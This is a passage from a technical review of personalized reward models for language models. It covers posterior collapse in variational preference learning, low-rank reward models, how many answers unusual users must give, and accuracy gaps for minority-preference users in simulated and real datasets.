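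Variational preference learning did worse than pooled models in later comparisons on less tidy data. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested it on real users from PRISM. It predicted about 58% of their choices, compared with 62% to 64% for pooled models of the same sizes, although those had more training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found it less accurate than a pooled model on all three benchmarks. The gap was 0.9 percentage points on PRISM and 3.8 points on a set of simulated users with very diverse tastes.

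### When a user's answers stop mattering

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method's encoder can fail by producing the same distribution for every user. They trained the method on their own versions of the UltraFeedback datasets, with two Llama 3 models and three values of β. On UF-P-4, the encoder failed this way in all six settings, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a pooled model. This failure is called posterior collapse because the posterior, the distribution for a user given their answers, becomes identical to the prior. Researchers already knew of it in other models with hidden vectors, but Kim and Kim were the first to report it in preference learning.

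They suggest two causes. The first is that human feedback is noisy and long, varied texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the hidden vector is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to do without it. The second is that the decoder already receives the full prompt and both responses, which are often enough to predict the choice. A pooled model got 62% on their version of UF-P-2, so it could learn a good deal without knowing who the user was. It could not have beaten 50% if the two types of user had disagreed about every pair.

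Once the scores no longer depend on z, an informative z adds a penalty without improving the predictions. Kim and Kim found that the encoder's means and variances differed between users early in training but soon drifted to 0 and 1, the values of the prior, where the penalty is zero.

A weaker penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse. On UF-P-2, Kim and Kim's smallest β produced a complete collapse with both language models, while a β ten times larger did not. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, blame the penalty for collapse in a version that keeps each user's data on the user's own device, especially when each user has little data. But Lucas and colleagues proved that in their linear model the penalty adds no bad solutions for training to get stuck in. The bad solutions already exist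 in the underlying probability model, which can attribute differences between people to noise instead of to z.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that exact collapse, where the posterior equals the prior, occurs if and only if the probability of the data is the same for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the user's answers given z, and this multiplication leaves the prior unchanged only when that probability does not vary with z. The theorem applies to the exact posterior, which an encoder only approximates, so a badly chosen encoder can collapse even when the exact posterior would not.

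In the linear model, collapse means that w is zero. This amounts to assuming that people don't differ, so τ² = 0 and the own-data weight ω is also zero, whatever n is. Shrinkage, by contrast, fades as a user gives more answers, so an unusual user can eventually get an accurate estimate. After a collapse, a user's answers have no effect, however many they give, until the developer retrains the model.

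Collapse can also affect only some dimensions of z. In Lucas and colleagues' linear model with a fixed noise level, training drops any dimension along which the data vary less than the assumed noise. A taste that only a few people have adds little variation to the data, so it would be among the first dropped. The model could then personalize on common disagreements but treat everyone alike on rare ones. This follows from the linear model, and Kim and Kim did not test it in reward models.

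### A repair based on inverted preferences

Kim and Kim tested whether the encoder was responding to a user's answers by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of the user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite choices. In a collapsed run on the Pets data, the encoder gave the real and imaginary users the same distribution. In a successful run, the imaginary user's mean was close to the real user's mean with its sign reversed, while the variance stayed the same. This makes sense because the two users have opposite tastes but have given equally informative answers.

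Their method, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to behave this way. It adds a term to the training loss that is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the two variances match. A second component reshapes the encoder's normal distribution into a more flexible one and keeps information that reverses when the answers are swapped separate from information that doesn't. A third lets the hidden vector rescale and shift the decoder's summary of each response, with a stronger effect when the user's preferences are clear.

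The table compares the methods at the middle value of β, which worked best for the original variational method. A dimension is active if the encoder's mean in that dimension varies noticeably between users.

| Dataset and base model | Pooled accuracy | Variational accuracy | Active dimensions | Swap-guided accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
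| UF-P-2, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

The repair prevented collapse in every setting Kim and Kim tried, and on UF-P-4 it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Since the data were the same, the original method had missed information about users that the data contained. On UF-P-2 the gain was only about 1 point. The original method had not collapsed there at this β, and around 90% of its dimensions were active, but it was no more accurate than the pooled model, so an encoder can evidently produce different vectors for different users without improving predictions.

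The swap-guided method still needs enough answers from each user. The main experiments supplied up to 8 pairs per user. When Kim and Kim supplied only 2 to 4, the method's lead over the pooled model on UF-P-4 with the smaller language model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. One would expect this drop from shrinkage, or simply from having less information about each user. The method had not collapsed, since most of the dimensions remained active.

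### Estimating uncertainty for each user

The variance the encoder produces can also indicate how far to trust an estimate. Lee and colleagues make more use of it in their variational reward factorization, which builds each user's reward from a small set of shared reward functions (8 or 12 in their experiments). Their encoder produces a separate normal distribution for each preference pair and combines them, giving more weight to pairs with lower variance. The combined estimate has variance 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance for pair i, which simplifies to σ²/n if all n pairs have the same variance σ².

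The method then compares the user's distribution with one distribution for each shared reward function, and gives the closest ones the most weight. Together, these distributions also replace the single normal distribution centered on zero as the prior, so the penalty pulls a user toward several common kinds of preference rather than one average. When Lee and colleagues put the single normal prior back, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM and from 95.3% to 91.7% on the simulated users with very diverse tastes. The penalty still pulls users who fit none of the common kinds toward them, and making it too strong lowered accuracy by concentrating users around the prior.

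Uncertainty also affects the predicted probabilities. If the shared reward functions disagree about a pair of responses and the user's weight is spread across them, the method divides the score difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that disagreement. A 2-point lead means an 88% chance that the user prefers the higher-scoring response when v = 0, but about 78% when v = 4.

This made the predicted probabilities better calibrated in most of the tests. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.084 for a pooled model to 0.027. The gap rose slightly on one of two versions of a Reddit summary dataset. Because the comparison was with a pooled model, some of the improvement may come from personalization rather than the treatment of uncertainty.

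Dividing a score difference by a positive number never changes its sign, so if shrinkage has reversed the predicted preference of an unusual user, the adjusted model still picks the wrong response, only with less confidence. The uncertainty estimate helps that user if the system responds to it, for example by asking another question. Poddar and colleagues tried this in their simulated robot tasks by choosing the questions whose answers would reveal the most about the hidden vector. They got the same performance with half as many questions.

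## Low-rank reward models and the number of answers an unusual user must give

In variational preference learning, the hidden vector can change a user's scores in any way the decoder learns. Low-rank reward models are more restrictive. They score every response on the same few components, which might correspond to detail or formality, and users differ only in how much weight each component gets. Fitting a new user means estimating only these few weights, which takes few answers.

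A low-rank reward model can fit an unusual user poorly for two reasons. The prior may pull the user's weights toward common values, which more answers will correct. The user may also have a taste that no combination of the model's components can express, and more answers don't help with that.

### Shared components and personal weights

For a user with weights w₁ to w_J, the reward for a response is

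user's reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Jφ_J

where φ₁ to φ_J are the response's scores on the J components. These scores are the same for everybody. Suppose the components are detail and humor, response A scores 2 and 0 on them, and response B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and −0.5 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of −0.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance that this user prefers A at about 92%.

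Three groups published nearly the same model in 2025. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, and Barreto and colleagues call the components reward features. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related model that treats each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. In one version, each user has an ideal point and prefers responses closer to it. The other version is a special case of the formula above.

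Training adjusts the components and all the training users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This can be unstable, partly because different combinations give identical predictions. For example, doubling a component and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of a table with a row for each user and a column for each preference pair. This is a standard way to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table. PReF also penalizes large weights.

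The training data must identify who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary pooled model, and the result was no more accurate than the pooled model. That model was trained on everyone's average preferences and had apparently not learned the features on which people differ.

For a new user, the developer freezes the components, collects some preference pairs and finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. This is logistic regression, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a false optimum. LoRe and PAL require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, while PReF and the reward-feature model also allow negative weights.

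PAL can start from the average of its existing users when someone hasn't answered anything. PReF adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which has the same effect as a normal prior centered on zero. Every response gets the same score when all weights are zero, so the penalty pulls PReF's estimate of a new user toward indifference rather than toward the average user. This weakens a preference but can't reverse it if the model has one component, while with several components it can change which response scores higher because it shrinks some weights more than others.

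### Reported data needs

PReF, the shared-structure model mentioned earlier, needed about 25 times less data than separate models for each user. In one of the datasets, each simulated user had two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as preferring long or short responses. Five answers from a new user were enough for PReF to overtake a pooled model, and with fewer than ten it led by 10–15% on a measure of how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses. PReF kept improving between 10 and 20 answers, while variational preference learning did not.

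A trial with 28 volunteers used the components learned from these simulated users. After each volunteer made 15 comparisons, PReF personalized the responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

The table shows the accuracy of LoRe and PAL for users who were not in the training data.

| Method and data | Answers per new user | Not personalized | Personalized |
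|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries, real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PAL, Reddit summaries, preferences based on length | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |

The gain on PRISM is large for four answers. On the same new users, Bose and colleagues got only 59.0% with PAL and 58.2% with variational preference learning, both below the pooled model. With the real Reddit raters, the gain from 50 answers was only 2.4 points.

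Barreto and colleagues simulated more complicated users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, including its length and its share of adverbs. Their model reached 54.8% accuracy after one answer, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten and 76.6% after thirty. Five answers helped much less than in the PReF experiments. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit the same few answers. The number of answers a method needs therefore depends heavily on how many tastes vary between people, and simulated users may differ in far fewer tastes than real ones.

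### Tastes that the components cannot express

Suppose a model has a single component, detail, and allows only non-negative weights. If response A is more detailed than response B, the difference in a user's rewards is

w × (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

so the model gives A at least a 50% chance with every user. For someone who dislikes detail, the best available weight is zero, which predicts a coin toss however many times that person picks the shorter response. If the weights must also sum to one, the only possible weight is 1, and everybody gets the same scores.

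Adding a component helps only if it favors brevity. If one component scores detail as φ and the other as −φ, weights of w and 1 − w give a reward of (2w − 1)φ, which can express anything from liking detail to disliking it. More generally, if every component scores A above B, so does every non-negative mixture of them, and the model cannot predict that anyone prefers B. Weights that sum to one also limit how strong a preference can be, because the difference in reward between two responses cannot exceed the largest difference on a single component.

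PAL's result on Reddit summaries shows that non-negative weights can work when people want opposite things. Most people in that dataset prefer longer summaries, and a minority prefer shorter ones. Chen and colleagues used two prototypes, so one could learn to favor short summaries, but only because the training data included people who preferred them.

LoRe's best simulated results come from users that Bose and colleagues created by mixing ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that summed to one. No user could dislike something that all ten models scored highly. Every user therefore fitted LoRe's assumptions, so the results don't test how LoRe handles users who don't.

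Negative weights let a model represent someone who dislikes what others like, but only if some component measures that quality. Suppose a person cares only about humor and the model has no component for it. If funny responses don't differ from others on the existing components, the fitted weights end up near zero and the predictions are no better than chance. If funny responses also tend to be long, the model will treat the person as someone who likes length, and further answers will make that estimate more certain. As the number of answers grows, the estimate settles on the closest reward the components can express, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the remaining error.

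Whether the model learns a component for a taste depends first on who rated the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's error on new people can exceed its error in training. Collecting more answers from the same raters cannot reduce this limit to zero, but adding raters can. For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a new rater. Their experiments typically used 60 raters. If 1% of people have some taste, a random panel of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

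Even when the panel includes such people, the usual ways of choosing components favor common tastes. Singular value decomposition keeps the patterns that explain the most variation, and a taste that few people have accounts for little of it. Bose and colleagues chose the number of components, between 2 and 50, by accuracy on held-out data. A component that raised accuracy from 50% to 90% for 1% of users would add only 0.4 points to the average, which is less than the variation of about one point in LoRe's accuracy from run to run.

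Extra components also have a drawback, because each one adds a weight to estimate for every user. On a version of PRISM with simulated annotations, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six components when each user gave 40 answers. Six components may well give the best average accuracy but still leave out a component that some people need.

The reward-feature experiments may show a ceiling of this kind. Accuracy rose only from 76.6% after 30 answers to 79.0% after 90, although the simulated users never contradicted their own preferences. The model may not have learned some of the 13 features, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. But it also had 32 weights to fit, which is a lot for 90 answers and could also explain the small gain.

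A written description of a user's preferences can include tastes that the components don't capture. PRISM's participants had written such descriptions, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave them to a language model as instructions. The resulting responses beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers. PReF did better on average, but a description might still work better for someone whose main taste has no component.

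### The feedback burden

Now suppose that the components can express a user's taste, so that only the prior stands in the way. For a single taste, the expected estimate is the own-data weight ω times the user's true preference plus (1 − ω) times the population mean. If the user is at distance D from the mean, the estimate is therefore off by (1 − ω)D on average. Substituting the formula for ω gives

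expected pull = D / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

where n is the number of answers, σ² the noise per answer and τ² the spread between people. To bring the pull down to some tolerance ε, the user must give

n ≥ (σ²/τ²)(D/ε − 1)

answers. The table uses the same values as before, τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, and assumes normally distributed preferences.

| Distance from the mean, D | People at least this far away | Answers for ε = 0.5 | Answers for ε = 0.25 |
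|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 32% | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 5% | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 20 | 44 |

A user at D = 3 has to give five times as many answers as a user at D = 1 to get the pull below 0.5. If other people agreed more closely, with τ² at 0.25 instead of 1, the user at D = 3 would need 80 answers instead of 20, even with the same tastes.

Getting the direction of a preference right is a different matter. Suppose the population mean is +m and a user's true preference is −a, on the other side of zero. The expected estimate has the right sign once the pull is smaller than a, which happens when

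n > (σ²/τ²)(m/a)

With m = 1, a user at −2 must give more than 2 answers, a user at −0.5 more than 8, and a user at −0.1 more than 40. So people who mildly disagree with the majority must give the most answers before the model gets their direction right, although they also lose the least when it gets it wrong.

These thresholds apply to the average estimate, but any one user's estimate is also noisy. For the user at −0.5, the estimate has only a 50% chance of pointing in the right direction after 8 answers, rising to about 75% after 20 and 90% after 40.

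Real preference pairs probably increase the number of answers needed. Only pairs whose responses differ in the relevant trait count toward n, so a question about humor doesn't help estimate a user's taste for detail. A choice between two very unequal responses is also nearly useless, because almost anyone's answer would be predictable.

### Yogurt purchases as a test

The best available test of the formula on real choices comes from marketing. Liu and Zhang analyzed the yogurt purchases of 98 American shoppers, who chose among four brands. They used two methods to predict each shopper's last three purchases from the earlier ones. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the mean and spread of tastes across all the shoppers, then shrinks its estimate of each shopper's tastes toward the mean. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets, received the shoppers' earlier purchases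 as examples. The table gives the share of held-out purchases for which each method's top choice was correct.

| Purchases per shopper | Shoppers | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% |

Hierarchical Bayes did better for shoppers with the shortest and longest histories, and worse for those in between. Liu and Zhang therefore claim that shrinkage harms atypical shoppers most when they have made 10 to 40 purchases.

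The avoidable harm from shrinkage can peak at a middling amount of data, even though the pull in the formula is strongest with the fewest answers. The harm depends on how well another method could do with the same answers, and with very little data every method has to guess. With the values used above, shrinkage raises the expected squared error of a user at D = 3, compared with that user's own average, by 1.9 after one answer, 2.2 after two and 0.4 after twelve.

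The evidence that atypical shoppers cause the gap is indirect, because Liu and Zhang did not measure whether errors were larger for more unusual shoppers. Five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of TabPFN's advantage in predicted probabilities, while the two methods were nearly equal for the median shopper. This could be because shrinkage badly hurt predictions for a few unusual people, or because a few shoppers made surprising purchases at the end.

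The counts are also small. In the group with 11 to 20 purchases, the difference is 11 purchases out of 99. The TabPFN version in the table was the best of 37 on these same held-out purchases, so the table overstates its performance.

Liu and Zhang also tried hierarchical Bayes with two more flexible priors, which can represent separate groups of shoppers instead of a single bell curve. These priors should have helped if the normal prior was pulling unusual shoppers toward the middle, but both did slightly worse overall. This counts against that explanation, although data from only 98 shoppers may have been too little to learn a more complicated prior. The study fits the idea that unusual people need long histories but doesn't establish it.

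### Choosing better questions

A system can get by with fewer answers if it chooses its questions instead of asking at random. PReF tracks how precisely the user's answers determine each combination of weights, then generates two responses that differ mainly in the least certain combination. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. If the proportional reduction were the same for everyone, the user at D = 3 would need about 8 answers instead of 20.

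Whether rare users benefit as much depends on how the system picks its questions. For example, a population might have two common types of user, at 48% each, and a rare type, at 4%. One question separates the two common types, and the rare type answers it the same way as the first common type. Another question separates the rare type from everyone else. If people answer reliably, the first question yields about 1 bit of information on average and the second yields 0.24 bits, so a system that maximizes expected information asks the first question first. After a rare user answers, the system assigns a 92% probability to the first common type. If it stops at 90% confidence, it never asks the second question and misclassifies the rare user.

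PReF's rule avoids this problem because it ignores how common each combination of weights is. It would select questions about a rare taste as readily as questions about a common one, provided that some component measures the rare taste. But if no component measures a taste, PReF's uncertainty measure doesn't include it, and no question will target it. Random questions might still produce some answers that the model fails to predict. A developer could look for such failures by holding out a few of each user's answers as a test. If the model still predicts someone's choices no better than chance after 20 or 30 answers, it is probably missing a component for that person.

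*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that uses no population prior. It helps a user choose from a fixed pool of 20 text responses or 40 images, and describes each candidate with a general-purpose numerical summary of its content rather than with components learned from other people's preferences. At each step, it finds the candidate that could beat the current favorite by the most under any preference still consistent with the user's answers. The user compares the two, and UserAlign rules out every preference that would have led to the opposite choice.

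Treating answers as noise-free amounts to setting σ² to zero, which makes ω equal to 1 and removes the pull toward other people. It also means that a careless click can make UserAlign rule out the user's true preference. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are usually clear and stable within a short session on one task.

UserAlign was tested with 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often those who followed their own tastes, instead of playing an assigned character, preferred the final choice to the AI model's standard response.

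| Task | Questions | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

A candidate picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 44% of the time. For food advice, five chosen questions did about as well as ten random ones. For images, the differences are within the margin of error, so it is uncertain whether choosing the questions reduces the number needed.

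This procedure does not put a user with unusual tastes at a disadvantage to the average person. But a language model or image generator produces all the candidates, and if none suits the user, UserAlign can only find the least bad one. It also starts again with every new request. Five or ten comparisons might be worthwhile for choosing the design of a video game character, but few people would make them before every reply from a chatbot. To avoid asking again, a system has to apply what it learned from one request to the next, which requires some assumption about which tastes go together. PReF and LoRe learn which tastes go together from other people's preferences.

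## Accuracy for majority and minority users in simulated populations

Shrinkage, collapse and missing components should all make a personalized reward model less accurate for people with uncommon preferences. This is hard to check in real datasets, which rarely show how unusual each person is because two people seldom judge the same pair of responses. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated two populations and compared accuracy for users with common and uncommon preferences. Every personalized method they tested was less accurate for users with uncommon preferences, and some were less accurate for those users than a pooled model.

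### How the simulations define a minority

The first population comes from Personal-LLM, a collection of prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten existing reward models. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users by mixing these reward models with different weights, much as Bose and colleagues did to test LoRe. A user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form a preference pair. Each user had 20 pairs for training and 20 for testing.

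To measure how common a user's preferences are, Zhao and colleagues calculated how often the other users agree with that user's pairs:

support rate of user u = [1 / (N(M − 1))] × Σᵢ Σᵥ A(v, i)

Here N is the number of u's pairs and M is the number of users. A(v, i) is 1 if another user v also gives the higher score to the response u preferred in pair i, and 0 otherwise. With 100 users and 20 pairs, each user's support rate is an average over 99 × 20 = 1,980 judgments. The 15 users with the lowest support rates count as the minority. Because this cutoff is relative, 15% of users would count as a minority even if the population agreed about almost everything.

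The weights come from a distribution so uneven that nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, so there are in effect about ten equally likely kinds of user. The Personal-LLM minority therefore consists of users whose choices the others tend to reject, and these users need not be of a rarer kind. The minority has only 15 users, so it may represent just one or two tastes.

The second population, based on the DSP dataset, does have rare types. Each prompt has five responses, one each in a business, academic, entertaining, literary and normal style. Of 500 simulated users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each of the other three. Each pair contains the response in the user's favorite style and one of the other four, picked at random. The support rate is the share of users with the same favorite, and the three 5% types form the minority.

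A perfect pooled model of the DSP population would rank the academic response first, the business response second and the other three tied for last. A minority user's favorite would always lose to the first two and have an even chance against each of the other two, so the model would get 25% of minority pairs right, compared with about 93% of majority pairs. A model that has learned the majority's tastes and applies them to everyone should therefore score far below 50% for the minority.

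### Personalized models that did worse than pooling

The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which each method picked the preferred response. GPO (group preference optimization) trains a network to predict new choices from examples of earlier ones. P-RLHF learns a list of numbers for each user's ID and puts it in front of the prompt.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
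|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |

On Personal-LLM, GPO was slightly more accurate than the pooled model for the majority but 23 percentage points less accurate for the minority. It predicted the wrong preference for 66% of minority pairs. Variational preference learning also did worse than the pooled model for the minority, but the difference was only 19 of 300 test pairs, which could be due to chance.

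On DSP, both methods were about as accurate as the pooled model for each group, as if they had no information about the user. Posterior collapse would produce this result in the variational method, though accuracy alone can't show that it happened. P-RLHF did much better, but the accuracy gap between majority and minority users was still 19 points on Personal-LLM and 9 on DSP.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating users' accuracy to their support rates. On Personal-LLM, a 10-point higher support rate was associated with an accuracy gain of about 7.7 points for the pooled model, 7.4 for the variational method, 8.0 for GPO and 5.2 for P-RLHF.

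### Grey sheep and other real users

Researchers who build recommender systems have known about this problem since at least 1999. They use the term grey sheep for the affected users, who only partly agree with any group of other users. In *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems, A Clustering Solution*, Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett identified 18 grey sheep among 943 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, and 157 among 1,214 users of a similar site, FilmTrust. Collaborative filtering made errors about 2% larger for grey sheep than for users in general on MovieLens, and 9% larger on FilmTrust.

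For each grey sheep, they ignored other people's ratings and trained a model on the genres, actors, keywords and reviews of the films that person had rated. This cut the error by 5% on MovieLens and 11% on FilmTrust compared with collaborative filtering. Training a separate model for each of these users was feasible because they had already rated a number of films.

Gras, Brun and Boyer found a larger gap among 123,053 MovieLens users in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations*. They used matrix factorization, which describes each user and film with a short list of numbers, much as a low-rank reward model does. The median error was 1.18 stars for grey sheep and 0.80 for all users, on a scale from half a star to five stars.

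Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found no such penalty in *P-GenRM*, a study of chatbot preferences. Their reward model writes a description of a user from three past choices and uses it to score new responses. They grouped users with similar descriptions into clusters of very unequal size. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3% over all test pairs and 65.2% when every cluster counted equally, so users in small clusters did about as well as the rest. But a small cluster does not imply a low support rate, because people with an unusual description may still make the same choices as everyone else on most pairs.

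Real raters may also disagree less than simulated ones. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a majority vote matches each person's own choices, and called anyone below 50% a minority user. Among the five people who had rated the most Reddit summaries, the lowest match rate was 81%. Five raters are too few to show how common minority users are, but the accuracy gaps in the simulations could easily be larger than in practice.

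### Why common preferences win

Zhao and colleagues blame the training loss, which adds up the prediction errors on everyone's pairs. Common preferences contribute more terms, so they have more influence on what the model learns. Gras and colleagues had given the same explanation for grey sheep. Zhao and colleagues add that people with rare preferences may supply fewer or noisier answers, but this can't explain their results, because every simulated user gave 20 pairs and never made a mistake.

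A model trained on a summed loss can minimize each user's part of the sum separately, without trading one user's accuracy for another's, if it has enough capacity and data and its input identifies each user exactly. The minority's small share of the sum matters only if something forces a trade-off between users, such as shared parameters or poor information about the user.

Poor information about users probably explains much of the gap on DSP. P-RLHF reached 70% accuracy for minority users, compared with 31% for the pooled model, without giving them extra weight in the loss. This is most likely because the ID lets the model tell users apart, although P-RLHF differs from the other methods in other ways too.

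The effect of the population prior is harder to separate from that of the loss. On DSP, the 5% share of literary users determines both their weight in the loss and the model's prior probability that a given user is one of them. An experiment could separate these effects by collecting more answers from each user while keeping the shares fixed, but Zhao and colleagues did not run one. With more answers, the pull of the prior should fade, while competition for shared parameters could continue.

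The gap may also have a simpler cause, which is too little training. *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024) reports that recommender systems need more passes through the training data to reach their best accuracy for niche users than for mainstream ones. Zhao and colleagues made two passes on Personal-LLM and one on DSP.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence about users with many answers. Their version of Personal-LLM has 333,000 samples and eight users, each simulated by a different reward model. The majority vote matched one user's choices 93% of the time but User 8's only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture User 8's preferences, while a separate model trained only on User 8's choices succeeded. P-RLHF had "only partial success" with User 8, even though it had the best average accuracy in the study.

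If this comparison used most of the data, the prior should have had little effect, and User 8's remaining disadvantage would point to competition for shared parameters. But User 8 is only one simulated user, and P-RLHF's loss also contains a term that trains a common default for all users, which might have pulled User 8 toward the others.

### Training a specialist for the minority

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is Pareto fairness optimization (PAFO). A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. The method first trains P-RLHF on all users, which produces a model that mostly reflects the majority. It then creates minority specialists by training copies of this model further on minority users' pairs alone.

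The last step, distillation, trains one final model to imitate all of these models. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each training pair, the specialist for the user's group estimates the probability that the user prefers one response to the other. The final model learns to match both this probability and the user's actual choice. It needs group labels only during training.

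Zhao and colleagues compared PAFO with two simpler remedies. Reweighting multiplies minority users' loss terms by a number greater than one, and regularization adds a penalty for unequal results across users.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
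| Reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Regularization | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

The specialist's results show that the minority's tastes are not inherently hard to predict. They don't show why P-RLHF predicts those tastes less well, because specialist training removes two possible causes at once. Minority users no longer compete with the majority in the loss, and the model no longer has to account for the possibility that a user belongs to the majority. PAFO's gain over P-RLHF for the minority is only about 29% of the specialist's gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

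One DSP user who likes literary writing asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. P-RLHF scored a rhyming answer 3.77 points below a plain one, which implies a 2% chance that the user prefers the rhyme. PAFO scored the rhyming answer 0.66 points above the plain one, which implies a 66% chance. Zhao and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

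Zhao and colleagues say that PAFO helps the minority without harming the majority. This is true on both datasets when PAFO is compared with P-RLHF, the model it starts from. On DSP, however, its majority accuracy of 78.72% is slightly below the pooled model's 78.76% and regularization's 78.98%. The gap with the pooled model is only three or four pairs out of 8,500, so it would be fair to call it no measurable loss. The majority figure also averages academic and business users, so a gain for one type could offset a loss for the other.

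PAFO's advantage over simpler remedies is less certain. On Personal-LLM, reweighting improved accuracy for both groups compared with P-RLHF, although Zhao and colleagues describe such remedies as trading one group's accuracy for another's. PAFO beat reweighting there by five of the minority's 300 test pairs, and the results have no error bars. Zhao and colleagues also tried only mild reweighting, with multipliers from 1.1 to 1.3. A 15% minority would need a multiplier of about 5.7 to have the same total influence as the majority. Among the settings that improved fairness, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy, so stronger reweighting might have helped the minority more, though probably with lower accuracy for the majority.

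PAFO didn't remove the link between accuracy and popularity either. On Personal-LLM, a support rate 10 points higher was still associated with accuracy about 4.2 points higher, and the gap between the groups was 16 points. The method would also be hard to apply to real people, because calculating the support rate on Personal-LLM required every user's opinion of every other user's pairs, which is easy to get only when users are simulated. Because the same users appear in training and testing, the results don't show how well PAFO would work for new users.

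### Giving more weight to users the model predicts badly

A developer who can't identify minority users can still see whose choices the model predicts badly. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information in a method called meta reward modeling. The method builds each user's reward from two shared components, as in a low-rank model, and learns starting weights that should fit a new user well after one small adjustment. The starting weights act as a shrinkage target because a single adjustment can't move far from them.

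During training, the method checks how well the adjusted weights predict each user's other choices. It multiplies a user's loss L by

1 / (1 + e^(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is a cutoff that separates the worse-predicted half of users from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With the paper's γ of 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the cutoff gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Both the starting weights and the shared components therefore adapt more to users whom the model serves badly.

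Cai and colleagues tested this on real PRISM users. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

| Version | All users | Worst-predicted 10% | Worst-predicted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% |
| Without extra weight for badly predicted users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 52.7% |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% |

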